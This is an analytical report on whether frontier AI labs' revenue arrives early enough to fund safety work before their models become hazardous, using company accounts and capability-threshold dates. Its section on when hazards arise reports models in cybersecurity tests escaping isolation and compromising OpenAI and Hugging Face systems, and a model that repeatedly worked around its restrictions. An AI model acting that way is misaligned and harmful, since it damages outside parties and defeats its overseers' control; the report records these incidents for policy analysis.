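# When frontier AI labs earn revenue, compared with when their models become hazardous

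## Revenue, hazards and safety funding: the terms and the question

A frontier lab is a company that trains some of the most capable AI models of the day. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are among the best known. Training these models is expensive, and some of them can do dangerous things, such as finding and exploiting unknown flaws in well-protected computer systems. Labs therefore also pay for safety work, which consists of research on making models safe, tests for dangerous abilities, safeguards on release, security and monitoring. Labs that sell their models argue that the sales help pay for this work. Whether the money comes early enough depends on when sales reached a useful size, when a model became dangerous, and how long the protective work took.

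### How a lab gets and spends money

Before a lab has anything to sell, it depends on support from others. Investors buy shares, or lend through notes that later turn into shares. Cloud companies, which rent out data centres, sometimes contribute computing time instead of cash. The lab can use it to run experiments but not to pay salaries. A lab inside a larger company can draw on its parent's profits, as Google DeepMind can draw on Google's advertising profits. Those profits came long before the dangerous models, but from a different business.

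Much of a lab's spending goes on computing. Research compute is the computing a lab uses for experiments and training, and inference compute is what it uses to run finished models for users. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that the training runs that produced named models made up only about a tenth of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024. The rest went on trial runs, artificial training data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released. So a lab pays most of a model's cost before anyone knows how well it will sell or how dangerous it will be. Safety work draws on the same budgets, since researchers need salaries and research compute, and a monitor that checks a model's actions uses inference compute every time it runs.

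Four figures describe how a frontier lab's business is doing, and they can differ widely. Suppose a hypothetical lab spends two years building its first model and starts selling in January of year 3. It sells $10 million that month and $10 million more each month after, reaching $120 million in December. Its recognised revenue, the sales it books in a period under accounting rules, is $780 million for the year. Its run rate, which scales recent monthly sales up to a full year, is $1.44 billion in December. Each dollar of sales costs the lab 40 cents to serve, mostly in computing, which leaves a gross margin of 60%, or $468 million. The lab also pays $60 million a month for staff and offices and $85 million a month for research compute. Its operating profit, which is revenue minus all running costs, including research, is therefore a loss of about $1.27 billion.

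A journalist could truthfully describe this lab as a $1.4 billion business with healthy margins, or as one that lost nearly as much as its run rate. Real coverage also switches between measures. The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO* valued the company at roughly 22 times annualised quarterly sales and, a sentence later, at 19 times an expected run rate. Operating profit also leaves out financing charges, which can outweigh everything else. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, attributes most of an $80 billion half-year loss to a non-cash change in the value of convertible notes.

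### From training to sale

A lab starts to earn revenue from a model late in the model's development. It first trains and tests the model, running some of the tests during training, and then usually uses it inside the company. Such use, before or without a sale, is called internal deployment. Maheshwari, O’Brien and colleagues write in *Risk Reporting for Developers’ Internal AI Model Use* that this period lasts weeks or months. Their example is Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with advanced hacking abilities, which was available inside the company for at least six weeks before the public heard of it.

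The lab uses the model internally during those weeks. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) lists the "privileged tasks" that matter most: AI research, engineering, generating training data, evaluating other models, safety research and maintaining the lab's infrastructure. A model doing this work may be very valuable to the lab, and may already be dangerous, while it earns nothing from customers.

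Sales can begin as early as limited release, when the lab gives selected customers access. General release opens the model to anyone who pays. Either release can be delayed. According to the campaign Not For Private Gain (2026), the chair of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee testified in court that the committee had twice formally requested a delay of models. Such a delay gives the lab more time to work on safeguards and postpones the model's revenue by the same amount of time.

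However, labs train each generation of models while selling the previous one. A company can therefore have large sales before its most dangerous model brings in any revenue, and the argument that revenue pays for safety depends heavily on this overlap.

### Capability thresholds

The labs have written their own definitions of when a model counts as dangerous. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, set in a lab's safety policy, at which the lab must add safeguards. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, compared the policies of twelve companies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found such thresholds in nine. The most common thresholds concerned help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research.

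To set a threshold, a lab describes a way severe harm could happen, then works out which capabilities a model would need to make it possible. OpenAI's "High" level for biology, for example, is the ability to give a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat, beyond what the tools available in 2021 could provide. The lab then runs tests meant to draw out the model's full capabilities and compares the results with the threshold.

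The level a model reaches also determines when safeguards are required. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not deploy a model at "High" until it has sufficiently minimised the risks, so it can put off some of the work by delaying the launch. At the next level, "Critical", the framework requires safeguards during development, "irrespective of deployment plans", so the obligation starts before there is a product. In *Path to Astra*, from September 2026, OpenAI placed a model at Critical for the first time, because of the model's hacking abilities.

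In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI has since called for an even earlier deadline. It wrote that labs should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and reward. It described the full version, a rigorous argument like those used in aviation and nuclear power, as an aspiration.

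Each company sets its own thresholds, and it takes time to test whether a model has crossed one. OpenAI first judged that Astra might be at Critical, then gathered more evidence before deciding that it was. The hazard date, H, is therefore the date by which a model is first known to have a dangerous capability or the date by which nobody can rule it out, whichever is earlier. This report uses the earlier date because a lab that waits for certainty runs the risk while it waits.

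### When hazards arise

Some hazards can arise before a model has any customers. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) lists theft of the model, misuse by the lab's own employees, and models that pursue unintended goals during training or internal use. Theft is the hardest of these to undo. A lab can end misuse by customers by withdrawing the model from sale, and can stop its own staff from using it, but a thief can still take the trained parameters as long as they exist.

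Accidents in testing also belong here, and at least one has affected systems outside the lab. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes internal cybersecurity evaluations in which models ran with reduced safeguards so that testers could see their full abilities. The models got around the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Nobody had instructed them to attack Hugging Face, and no sale was involved.

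Selling access to a model gives customers the chance to misuse it. A criminal with an ordinary account might use the model to write an attack. A lab with more customers is likely to serve more such people, so this hazard tends to grow with revenue. It is also the hazard the lab can control most, since the lab can filter requests, watch accounts and close them.

Once a lab sells access to a model, other developers can copy its abilities by training their own models on its answers, a technique called distillation. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax, a Chinese developer, extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude for this purpose. If the copy is an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download and run, the safeguards on the original service don't restrict the people who use it. Useful safety work then has to take other forms, such as repairing the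 software that attackers would target. OpenAI calls the time left for such repairs before offensive abilities become widely available a "defender's window".

### Lead times and the test

The lead time of safety work, D, is the time from when someone funds it to when it is usable, and it ranges from weeks to years. A filter that blocks a known type of request can be ready in weeks. Rebuilding the controls around a new kind of model takes longer, though not always much longer. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused internal access to a model that kept working around its restrictions, wrote new tests based on the failures, retrained the model, and added a monitor that follows whole sequences of actions. The company then restored limited access, apparently within a few months.

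Security against a well-funded thief requires hardware, buildings and hiring, which might take a year or two. The longest lead times are for research on problems with no known solution. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) recommends that, before any internal use, labs test models for scheming, the covert pursuit of goals their developers did not intend. Nobody can say with confidence how many years it will take to develop a reliable test, or whether more money would speed this up.

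The revenue date, R, is the date on which sales reach a stated mark. Revenue comes in time only if

R ≤ H − D

The right-hand side is the last date on which funding the work can still help. The difference, R − (H − D), is the funding gap, which measures how long after that date the revenue arrived. A negative gap means that the revenue arrived before that date.

The invented lab makes its first sales in January of year 3. In October of that year, monthly sales of $100 million leave $60 million after the cost of serving customers. That just covers staff and offices, so sales cover every cost except research compute. If sales keep growing at the same pace and the other costs stay flat (a generous assumption), the lab's first month of operating profit is January of year 5. If its testers find in that same month that they can't rule out a dangerous hacking ability in its newest model, H is also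 January of year 5.

| Safety work and its lead time | Money needed by | R = first sales (Jan, year 3) | R = costs covered except research compute (Oct, year 3) | R = operating profit (Jan, year 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request filter, 2 months | Nov, year 4 | 22 months early | 13 months early | 2 months late |
| Security upgrade, 18 months | July, year 3 | 6 months early | 3 months late | 18 months late |
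| Research programme, 4 years | Jan, year 1 | 24 months late | 33 months late | 48 months late |

For the security upgrade, the table gives three different answers, although only the revenue mark changes along the row and the lab, hazard and accounts stay the same. In the last column, every kind of safety work is late even though profit and hazard arrive in the same month.

No single mark is correct. First sales show that customers have begun to pay, though in this example the first month's $10 million would not cover salaries. Operating profit is a much stricter mark, because from then on the lab could pay for everything, including safety, without outside funding. Anyone who says that revenue funds safety should specify which mark they mean. If that mark comes late, safety work could still have been funded before then, but the money had to come from something other than sales.

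### The two starting claims

Anthropic has made the most direct case for commercial success. *Claude's constitution*, which sets out how the company's models should behave, describes that success as central to Anthropic's mission because it "allows us to do research on frontier models". The argument is that powerful AI may well be coming regardless of what any single company does, and if so, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave it to others. Staying there costs more than charity is likely to provide, and some dangers may show up only in the most capable models, so a lab that can't afford to build those models can't study those dangers. Sales of a fairly safe model can then pay for work on a more dangerous one the following year.

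Another argument is that using a model can reveal failures that tests before deployment miss. OpenAI says this happened with its long-running model. That supports gradual deployment, but it is a weaker argument for earning revenue, since the users were OpenAI's own staff and nobody was paying.

People who think revenue comes too late to fund safety point first to hazards that arise before a model is sold. METR compares AI with dangerous pathogens and nuclear technology, for which society demands strong security long before deployment. It wants labs to secure their models before developing more powerful ones, and to test for dangerous abilities before widespread internal use at the latest. On that schedule, a lab could have to pay for securing and testing its first dangerous model when it has income only from weaker products, or none at all.

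Another worry is that safety must compete with other claims on revenue. Fortune reports that Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly because they thought it put too much emphasis on commercial products over safety, and they now run a fast-growing business themselves. Tully reports that most of Anthropic's computing contracts, by value, oblige it to pay whether or not it uses the capacity. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so it must "balance" stockholders' financial interests against its stated purpose and the interests of the people it affects, according to *Form S-1* (2026), its prospectus for selling shares to the public. The political scientist Sarah Kreps, interviewed in Ortutay's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), expects the real test to come if that benefit "becomes costly". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as already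 playing down the company's willingness to bear real costs for safety.

Even if the two camps agreed on when labs earn revenue and when models become hazardous, they could still disagree about how to count investment. A lab raises capital years before it makes a profit because investors expect the profit, so a defender of the commercial route can reasonably count that capital as an early benefit of expected commercial success. Critics reply that investors want their money back with a return, which puts the lab under more pressure to make sales on time.

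## What company accounts show about when the money came

Anthropic and OpenAI both sell AI models on a large scale, and enough of their accounts are public to show when their revenue came in. By autumn 2026, both had taken in far more from investors than from customers. Anthropic's sales did not cover its computing bill until early 2026, and in the third quarter of that year OpenAI was still losing more than a dollar for every dollar of sales.

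### Anthropic

Anthropic started in 2021 and first published its accounts on 26 October 2026, in the prospectus for its share sale. It added third-quarter figures a week later. The table takes annual and earlier quarterly figures from *AI* (Parekh, 2026), and later ones from *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) and Sacra, a company research firm. The loss for early 2026 is calculated by subtracting totals from these sources, and the cost ratios for the first and third quarters of that year by dividing them.

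| Period | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure cost per dollar of revenue | Operating profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $41 million | – | – |
| 2024 | $386 million | – | – |
| 2025 | $4.6 billion | $2.51 (first quarter only) | – |
| Jan–Mar 2026 | $4.7 billion | 72 cents | $1.67 billion loss |
| Apr–June 2026 | $11.6 billion | 48 cents | $974 million profit |
| July–Sept 2026 | $17.0 billion | 58 cents | $567 million loss |

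The cost ratio fell because revenue grew much faster than compute costs. Between the second quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, revenue grew almost fifteenfold and compute costs grew fourfold. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) explains that Anthropic had committed to its capacity in advance, so its compute bill did not rise and fall with demand.

The resulting profit lasted one quarter. Between July and September, Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of computing under short-term commitments, which cost much more than capacity under its multi-year contracts. It also booked $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching its employees' gifts to charity, without which it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. Competition may also have contributed to the loss. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*,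 reports that lower prices on new models and contract discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters, while quarterly growth slowed from 144% to 47%.

Anthropic has done better in cash than in operating profit. Its operations generated $3.9 billion of cash in the first half of 2026, after using $1.5 billion in the first half of 2025. The 2026 total reached $6.6 billion by the end of September, so operations generated roughly $2.7 billion in the third quarter, when the company reported an operating loss. Cash flow is arguably the more useful measure of what Anthropic could have spent, since a lab pays its safety researchers' salaries and its computing bills largely in cash.

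The date when revenue "arrived" therefore depends on which mark is used, as in the invented example. Anthropic had sales in 2023, but the $41 million would have covered little of its costs. The prospectus figures are too coarse to show when sales covered every cost except research compute, but Epoch AI, a research group, has made a rough split of 2025 costs from press reports of the company's own late-year projections. It puts total expenses at $9.7 billion, including $4.1 billion for training models and $2.7 billion for serving customers, which leaves about $2.9 billion for staff and everything else. Projected sales of $4.5 billion were about $1.1 billion less than the costs other than training. Anthropic probably passed this mark in early 2026, when revenue first exceeded the whole compute bill. It made its first operating profit one quarter later but had not achieved a lasting one by September.

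Using run rates would put several of these dates earlier, but only recognised revenue counts money that could already have been spent. Anthropic's run rate was $9 billion at the end of 2025, according to R&D World, nearly twice the revenue it recognised that year. By late May 2026 the run rate was about $47 billion, while recognised revenue for the first half of the year was $16.3 billion.

Investors had meanwhile put $141.1 billion into Anthropic. Its sales from 2023 to June 2026 total about $21.3 billion, so it had received between six and seven times as much from investors as from customers. Parekh puts its cash and short-term investments at $131.7 billion at the end of June, and Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic has spent very little. The share sale in November raised a further $81.3 billion, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record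 IPO* (2026).

### What Anthropic has promised to pay

The company's future commitments, mostly for computing, are on a similar scale. Press reports in October and November 2026 put them at between $276 billion and $901 billion. The reports all drew on the same prospectus and its amendments, and differ mainly in which contracts they count.

The smallest total, $276 billion, comes from *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026), which adds up the minimum that Anthropic owes Google ($121.3 billion), Amazon ($110.0 billion) and Microsoft ($44.9 billion) whether or not it uses the capacity. Tully counts seven contracts worth $630 billion, including some with suppliers such as SpaceX, and estimates that Anthropic can't cancel 70% of that, or $441 billion. Going by its title, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) gives a maximum for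 spending rather than a minimum like Sean's.

Parekh and Mowshowitz both arrive at about $800 billion, which includes further agreements such as some $161 billion of five-year leases on Google-designed chips supplied through Broadcom. Anthropic left the total blank in its October prospectus, then on 2 November reported $895.4 billion for purchases and leases, including contracts signed after the end of September. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) gives the latest figure, $900.9 billion, from an amendment of 10 November. Some of the growth reflects new or larger contracts. The commitment to Google's cloud alone rose by $6.8 billion in a week. The $900.9 billion is the best figure for everything Anthropic has agreed to pay, while Tully's $441 billion is closer to what it would owe if it withdrew from the agreements.

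Most of these commitments fall due far in the future, about half of them after 2030, but $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 2026. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, multiplied by four, is $67.8 billion, so if sales stopped growing, the first year's commitments would exceed the company's revenue even before it paid salaries. Customers have made no matching promise and can leave at any time, as Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. Williams (2026) estimates in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* that annual revenue has to reach hundreds of billions of dollars for the company to recoup the spending.

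Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in December 2025 that Anthropic must order its computing years ahead, when it can only guess at future sales. If it buys too little, it loses customers, and if it buys too much, it may be unable to pay. He said Anthropic plans around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of what it expects.

These contracts matter for safety because, in a bad year, a lab must still make fixed payments to its cloud provider but can cut its safety team's budget. However, using computing the lab already has to pay for costs nothing extra. If sales fell short of expectations, Anthropic's safety researchers might have more computing available but fewer colleagues to run experiments.

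### OpenAI

OpenAI has filed paperwork for a share sale but has not set a date. Its audited accounts for 2024 and 2025 became public because the journalist Ed Zitron obtained them. Zitron writes in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* that the Financial Times independently verified the documents. The accounts contain the following figures.

| $ billion | 2024 | 2025 |
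|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 3.70 | 13.07 |
| Cost of revenue | 2.65 | 7.50 |
| Research and development | 7.81 | 19.18 |
| Sales and marketing | 1.11 | 5.73 |
| General and administrative | 0.91 | 1.57 |
| Operating loss | 8.78 | 20.92 |

OpenAI spent more on research than it earned in revenue in both years. Without any research spending, it would still have lost about $1 billion in 2024 and $1.7 billion in 2025. So even with $13 billion of sales, OpenAI did not earn enough to cover its other costs. One reason may be the cost of serving people who don't pay. TechSpot reports that ChatGPT has more than 900 million weekly users but only about 50 million subscribers.

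OpenAI's operating loss of $20.92 billion in 2025 is the relevant figure for whether sales paid for the work, but other loss figures are reported. The net loss was $60.35 billion, mostly because the company revalued investors' rights when it became a for-profit business. Of that, $38.53 billion was attributable to OpenAI itself. TechSpot removes the revaluation and suggests that a loss of about $8 billion better reflects the underlying operations, but that is hard to reconcile with the operating loss.

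OpenAI's losses continued in 2026. The Decoder's *OpenAI tripled revenue to $5.7 billion in Q1* gives an operating loss of $9.3 billion for the first quarter. In the second quarter, revenue was $6.7 billion and the adjusted operating loss, which excludes employees' stock pay, was $10.1 billion. Revenue rose by almost half to $10 billion in the third quarter, as The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* first reported from figures OpenAI had given its investors. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, relays an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion for that quarter from documents seen by The Wall Street Journal. The Chinese financial news site 金融界, in *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), puts stock pay at $2.6 billion for the quarter, which would make the full loss about $13.5 billion.

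OpenAI's losses are shrinking relative to its revenue. It lost $1.50 on an adjusted basis for each dollar of revenue in the second quarter and $1.09 in the third. It has told investors that it hopes to make a profit by 2030.

Comparing OpenAI's revenue with Anthropic's requires some care because the companies count sales through cloud partners differently. Anthropic includes the full value of these sales, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some of them. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through the marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*), so the difference could matter a good deal. It affects operating profit much less, provided that Anthropic books its partners' cut as a cost. The two companies' operating profits are clearly far apart.

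### Whether GPT-5 paid for itself

Amodei and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, have both defended company-wide losses by saying that each model earns enough to cover its own development, and that the company loses money only because it is already building a larger successor. If that were right, a lab could expect revenue from each dangerous model to cover the cost of its safeguards eventually, though still not in advance.

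Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026), in *Can AI companies become profitable?*, tested the claim on GPT-5, which OpenAI released on 7 August 2025 and replaced with GPT-5.2 on 11 December. They work at Epoch AI, which has commercial relationships with OpenAI and Anthropic. Nobody outside OpenAI has revenue figures for single models, so they treated everything OpenAI sold in those four months as one bundle.

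OpenAI had its first month of revenue above $1 billion in July and ended the year at about $1.7 billion a month. One estimate assumes steady exponential growth between those points, which gives an average of about $1.5 billion a month and a total of roughly $6 billion.

Press reports gave OpenAI a 33% gross margin on its computing for 2025, which implies that it spent about $8.8 billion running its models that year. Sevilla and colleagues assumed that this spending rose in proportion to revenue, which put a little over $4 billion of it in the GPT-5 months. Gross profit for those months was therefore about $2 billion, a margin of around 30%.

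Staff, marketing and administration used up most of what was left. The staff figure of about $1 billion is based on a guess that 40% of employees' pay went towards running products and the rest towards research. After these costs the bundle roughly broke even, with a central estimate of −5% and a range from −30% to 10%. These estimates exclude a payment to Microsoft of about 20% of revenue, which would have pushed the bundle into a loss.

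The cost of developing GPT-5 was harder to estimate because the model drew on years of earlier work and some of the research done for it will help later models. Sevilla and colleagues chose a deliberately short window, from the release of OpenAI's previous reasoning model, o3, in mid-April to the launch of GPT-5 in August. They estimated OpenAI's research spending for 2025 at $15 billion, mainly $8.3 billion for computing and $4.6 billion for staff pay. With spending growing 2.3-fold a year, about 35% of the annual total fell in the window. That is roughly $5 billion, compared with $2 billion of gross profit over GPT-5's whole time as OpenAI's leading product.

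The audited accounts that Zitron later published show research spending of $19.18 billion, over a quarter more than the estimate, and 35% of that is $6.7 billion. They also show a lower cost of revenue than Sevilla and colleagues had assumed, which would raise gross profit for the four months to about $2.6 billion. Some of that improvement may come from how costs are classified, because OpenAI seems to book part of the computing for free users under marketing. Even with gross profit at $2.6 billion, the shortfall grows from about $3 billion to about $4 billion.

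When Sevilla and colleagues included GPT-5.2 and its first three months of sales, gross profit rose to about $4 billion and research spending to more than $7 billion. They thought the bundle might break even after another three months. They also argue that a loss on one model can be a sensible investment if it attracts customers and teaches the lab how to build the next. But later profits could not fund GPT-5's testing and safeguards, which OpenAI had to complete before August 2025. Earlier models had not produced a surplus to pay for that work either, given the losses of 2024, so investors paid for it.

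The short sales period also makes delay expensive. A model that sells for four months at $1.5 billion a month and a 30% margin earns about $450 million of gross profit a month. If a competitor's schedule determines when the model becomes outdated, a lab that delays release by a month for extra safety testing gives up a quarter of the model's total gross profit. The actual loss is smaller, because customers keep paying for the older model in the meantime.

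### Labs with little revenue of their own

Several labs have reached or approached the frontier with much smaller sales than Anthropic or OpenAI, or with none. Two Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax, had to publish accounts to sell shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. According to their listing documents, Z.ai had revenue of about 312 million yuan ($43 million) in 2024 and spent about seven times as much on research. MiniMax had revenue of about $30 million and spent roughly six times that on research. OpenAI spent about twice its revenue on research that year. Both Chinese companies raised money from the public while sales covered only a small fraction of their research, and investors' money also had to pay for any safety work they did.

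Their accounts also limit one form of the commercial argument. If a lab can build capable models on $30 million of annual sales, it can create a hazard before it has the revenue to manage it. Anthropic accused MiniMax of copying Claude's abilities through millions of exchanges, and such copying may partly explain how MiniMax managed on so little.

Google DeepMind's parent, Alphabet, does not publish a separate profit figure for it. DeepMind's British subsidiary reported its first profit for 2020, but its revenue came from other companies in the group, so the profit depended on what Alphabet chose to pay for DeepMind's services. Knowing when DeepMind first earned revenue would therefore be of little help in working out when it could afford anything, because its safety budget has been limited by how much of the group's advertising profits Alphabet wanted to give it.

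xAI, the developer of Grok, moved into a similar position in February 2026, when it became part of Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX. SpaceX raised $75 billion in its own share sale that June, according to CBS News. It also rents computing to Anthropic, so part of the money that Anthropic raised, or earned from its customers, now goes to the owner of a rival lab.

A parent-funded lab in effect has a very early revenue date, so it easily passes the test R ≤ H − D. This makes such labs a useful comparison. If late revenue held back safety work, DeepMind should have had the least trouble paying for it. Alphabet's accounts do not show whether DeepMind spent more on safety than other labs, or spent it sooner.

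By contrast, Safe Superintelligence, which former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, planned to sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligent system. Investors gave it about $3 billion within a year, so a lab can raise a large sum with no product and an explicit promise not to rush one out. But OpenAI spent that much on research in about two months of 2025. Safe Superintelligence's investors presumably still expect to be repaid, but later and from larger profits.

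### Investors' money as an advance on revenue

Defenders of the commercial route can object that expected sales help labs early by attracting investors' capital. On that view, it matters little whether the revenue arrives in 2026 or 2030, and a positive funding gap is only a matter of bookkeeping.

This argument has considerable support. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026, four years before it hopes to make a profit. Sevilla and colleagues point out that investors treat early losses as normal in fast-growing technology companies, and cite Uber, which ran up a deficit of $32.5 billion over 14 years before its first profitable year. Anthropic's cash position is stronger evidence. In June 2026 the company still had $131.7 billion of the $141.1 billion it had raised, so it had used less than $10 billion of investors' money, net, since it was founded. A lack of cash was therefore not what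 limited its safety work in the half-year to June 2026.

The timing of the capital supports the objection less well. Parekh reports that financing brought Anthropic $110.8 billion in the first half of 2026. The company had raised about $30 billion in the previous five years, so nearly four-fifths of the money arrived in the same six months that sales rose fourteenfold from a year earlier. Investors did put in money before Anthropic made a profit, but the amount followed sales. A safety programme that took four years and was needed by 2026 would have had to start in 2022, when Anthropic had hardly any sales and only a small part of its eventual capital.

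An advance also comes with conditions, unlike a lab's own profits. Some of Anthropic's computing suppliers are also its shareholders and lenders, as Zinner shows, so part of what they invest returns to them as payment for data centres. In 2025, OpenAI paid Microsoft, a large shareholder, $17.2 billion, more than OpenAI's total revenue for the year. Such investors have more reason to back a lab that will buy a great deal of computing than one that would use the same capital on a long research programme with nothing to sell at the end.

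Investors could also stop advancing money to labs before they earn it themselves. The Decoder judged that OpenAI, with more than $73 billion in cash and securities in early 2026, had no immediate need for new capital, but that a price war could change this. OpenAI has since cut its own prices aggressively. A profitable lab can get through a year in which investors lose interest, but one that still loses a dollar for each dollar of sales has to cut something, and research with no near-term product is an obvious candidate. The evidence also comes only from companies that raised money, so it leaves out any lab that wanted to spend heavily on safety but could not find funding.

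The objection is therefore right that money was available, but wrong that the date of sales doesn't matter. Anthropic and OpenAI could pay for safety work before they made profits, without waiting for money from customers. But this means that safety was funded by expected revenue, and a lab can keep raising money against expected revenue only while investors believe in its growth.

### What the accounts leave out

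None of these accounts has a line for safety. OpenAI's divide spending into cost of revenue, research, marketing and administration, and safety work would be spread across these categories. The pay of a researcher who studies deception in models would count as research. The computing for a monitor that checks customers' requests would probably fall under cost of revenue, and some security spending under administration. The accounts show only that OpenAI's safety research in 2025 cost less than $19.18 billion.

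Anthropic's figures are even harder to break down. Sacra notes that the company's compute and infrastructure expense includes more than the cost of serving customers, so the ratio of 48 cents per dollar is not a gross margin. Epoch AI could not separate Anthropic's staff costs from its other expenses. The accounts do show a $2.0 billion charge for matching employees' donations, but the company's own spending on safety is harder to identify.

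Even if accounts had a separate line for safety spending, companies would have to judge what to include in it. Training a model to follow instructions reliably makes it both safer and easier to sell, and a company that wanted to look careful could count the whole cost as safety. Testing a model's hacking abilities helps the safety team, but also helps engineers who want to improve those abilities.

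A company's revenue total also combines money from all its customers. Nolan reports Anthropic's estimate that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers it later found were breaking its usage policies. That would be about $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion of the $33.2 billion it recognised in the first nine months of the year. The estimate does not separate dangerous violations from harmless ones, and many may have been harmless.

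Finally, company accounts show when money came in, but not when a model inside the company gained a capability. In the amendment reporting its return to an operating loss, Anthropic also warned that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatically faster AI progress caused by AI. Financial statements don't record when a model became capable of causing that.

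## When dangerous capabilities appeared compared with when they were sold

The safety ratings that labs publish when they launch models indicate when those models became hazardous. They put Anthropic's first hazardous model in May 2025 and OpenAI's in July 2025. Anthropic had its first profitable quarter about a year later, while OpenAI has yet to make a profit and was still making large losses in autumn 2026. Safety work that takes two years would have needed money in 2023 to be ready for these models. Anthropic had almost no sales that year, and OpenAI sold far more but was unprofitable.

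### Dates for five models

The table gives the main dates for the first models that either company treated as seriously dangerous. A dash means the lab has not published a date.

| Model | Why it counts as hazardous | First internal use | Limited access | General sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic could not rule out serious help with weapons of mass destruction | – | – | 22 May 2025 |
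| ChatGPT agent | OpenAI's first "High" rating in biology | – | – | 17 July 2025 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | OpenAI's first "High" rating in cybersecurity | – | – | 5 February 2026 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | It could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems | 24 February 2026 | 7 April 2026 | None |
| Claude Fable 5 | It belongs to the same class as Mythos Preview | – | – | 9 June 2026 |

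*Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* (Crouse, 2025) dates the announcement of Claude Opus 4 to 22 May 2025. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections for any model that reaches its threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or that the company hasn't established is well below that threshold. Anthropic had decided that its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need ASL-3. It could not yet say the same of Opus 4, so it switched the protections on. May 2025 is therefore a hazard date in the sense that Anthropic could not rule out the hazard.

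OpenAI took a similar step eight weeks later. It treated ChatGPT agent, a system that browses the web and completes tasks for its user, as High in biology, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm. The two companies test their models separately, so the close dates are some evidence that these abilities were arriving in mid-2025. The evidence isn't strong, because each company could see what the other was doing.

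The cybersecurity rating came the following February. OpenAI rates a model High if it could automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate the discovery and use of software flaws that matter in practice. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes three tests, each for a skill that attackers had needed in past incidents of severe harm. The tests require a model to solve professional-level hacking puzzles, find real flaws in web applications, and carry out a multi-step attack on a simulated network. Every earlier model had failed at least one test or otherwise fallen short. GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, passed all three, and OpenAI concluded that it could no longer rule out the High level.

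Mythos Preview is the only one of the five with a published date for first internal use. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that early signs during training worried the company enough that, for the first time, it held a 24-hour review of a model's behaviour before letting staff use it widely. Staff began using the model on 24 February. In testing, it found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. On 7 April, Anthropic gave access to a small group of organisations that maintain important software, for defensive work only. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reported that the company had announced no plans for a commercial release at that point.

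Anthropic held the model back because it considered it too dangerous to sell, although no threshold required it to do so. It states in a footnote that the decision did not stem from its Responsible Scaling Policy, under which it still judged catastrophic risks to be low. Anyone who looked only for crossed thresholds would have missed this model.

Anthropic put a model of this class, Fable 5, on general sale nine weeks later, on 9 June (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*). Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview that Anthropic offers only to vetted users. In Fable 5, separate AI systems check requests, and an older model answers those that concern hacking or most areas of biology and chemistry. Anthropic said that the older model answered requests in fewer than 5% of sessions. Anthropic had also charged for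 the limited release of Mythos Preview, at more than twice the price of either new version, but it has not published what it earned from that release.

Those sales were interrupted after the launch, when Anthropic suspended access to both Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It later restored access. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* mentions export controls on Mythos 5 and says that some American organisations got the model back after the US government approved it. A lab that planned to fund safeguards from sales of its most dangerous model would have had to cope with that interruption.

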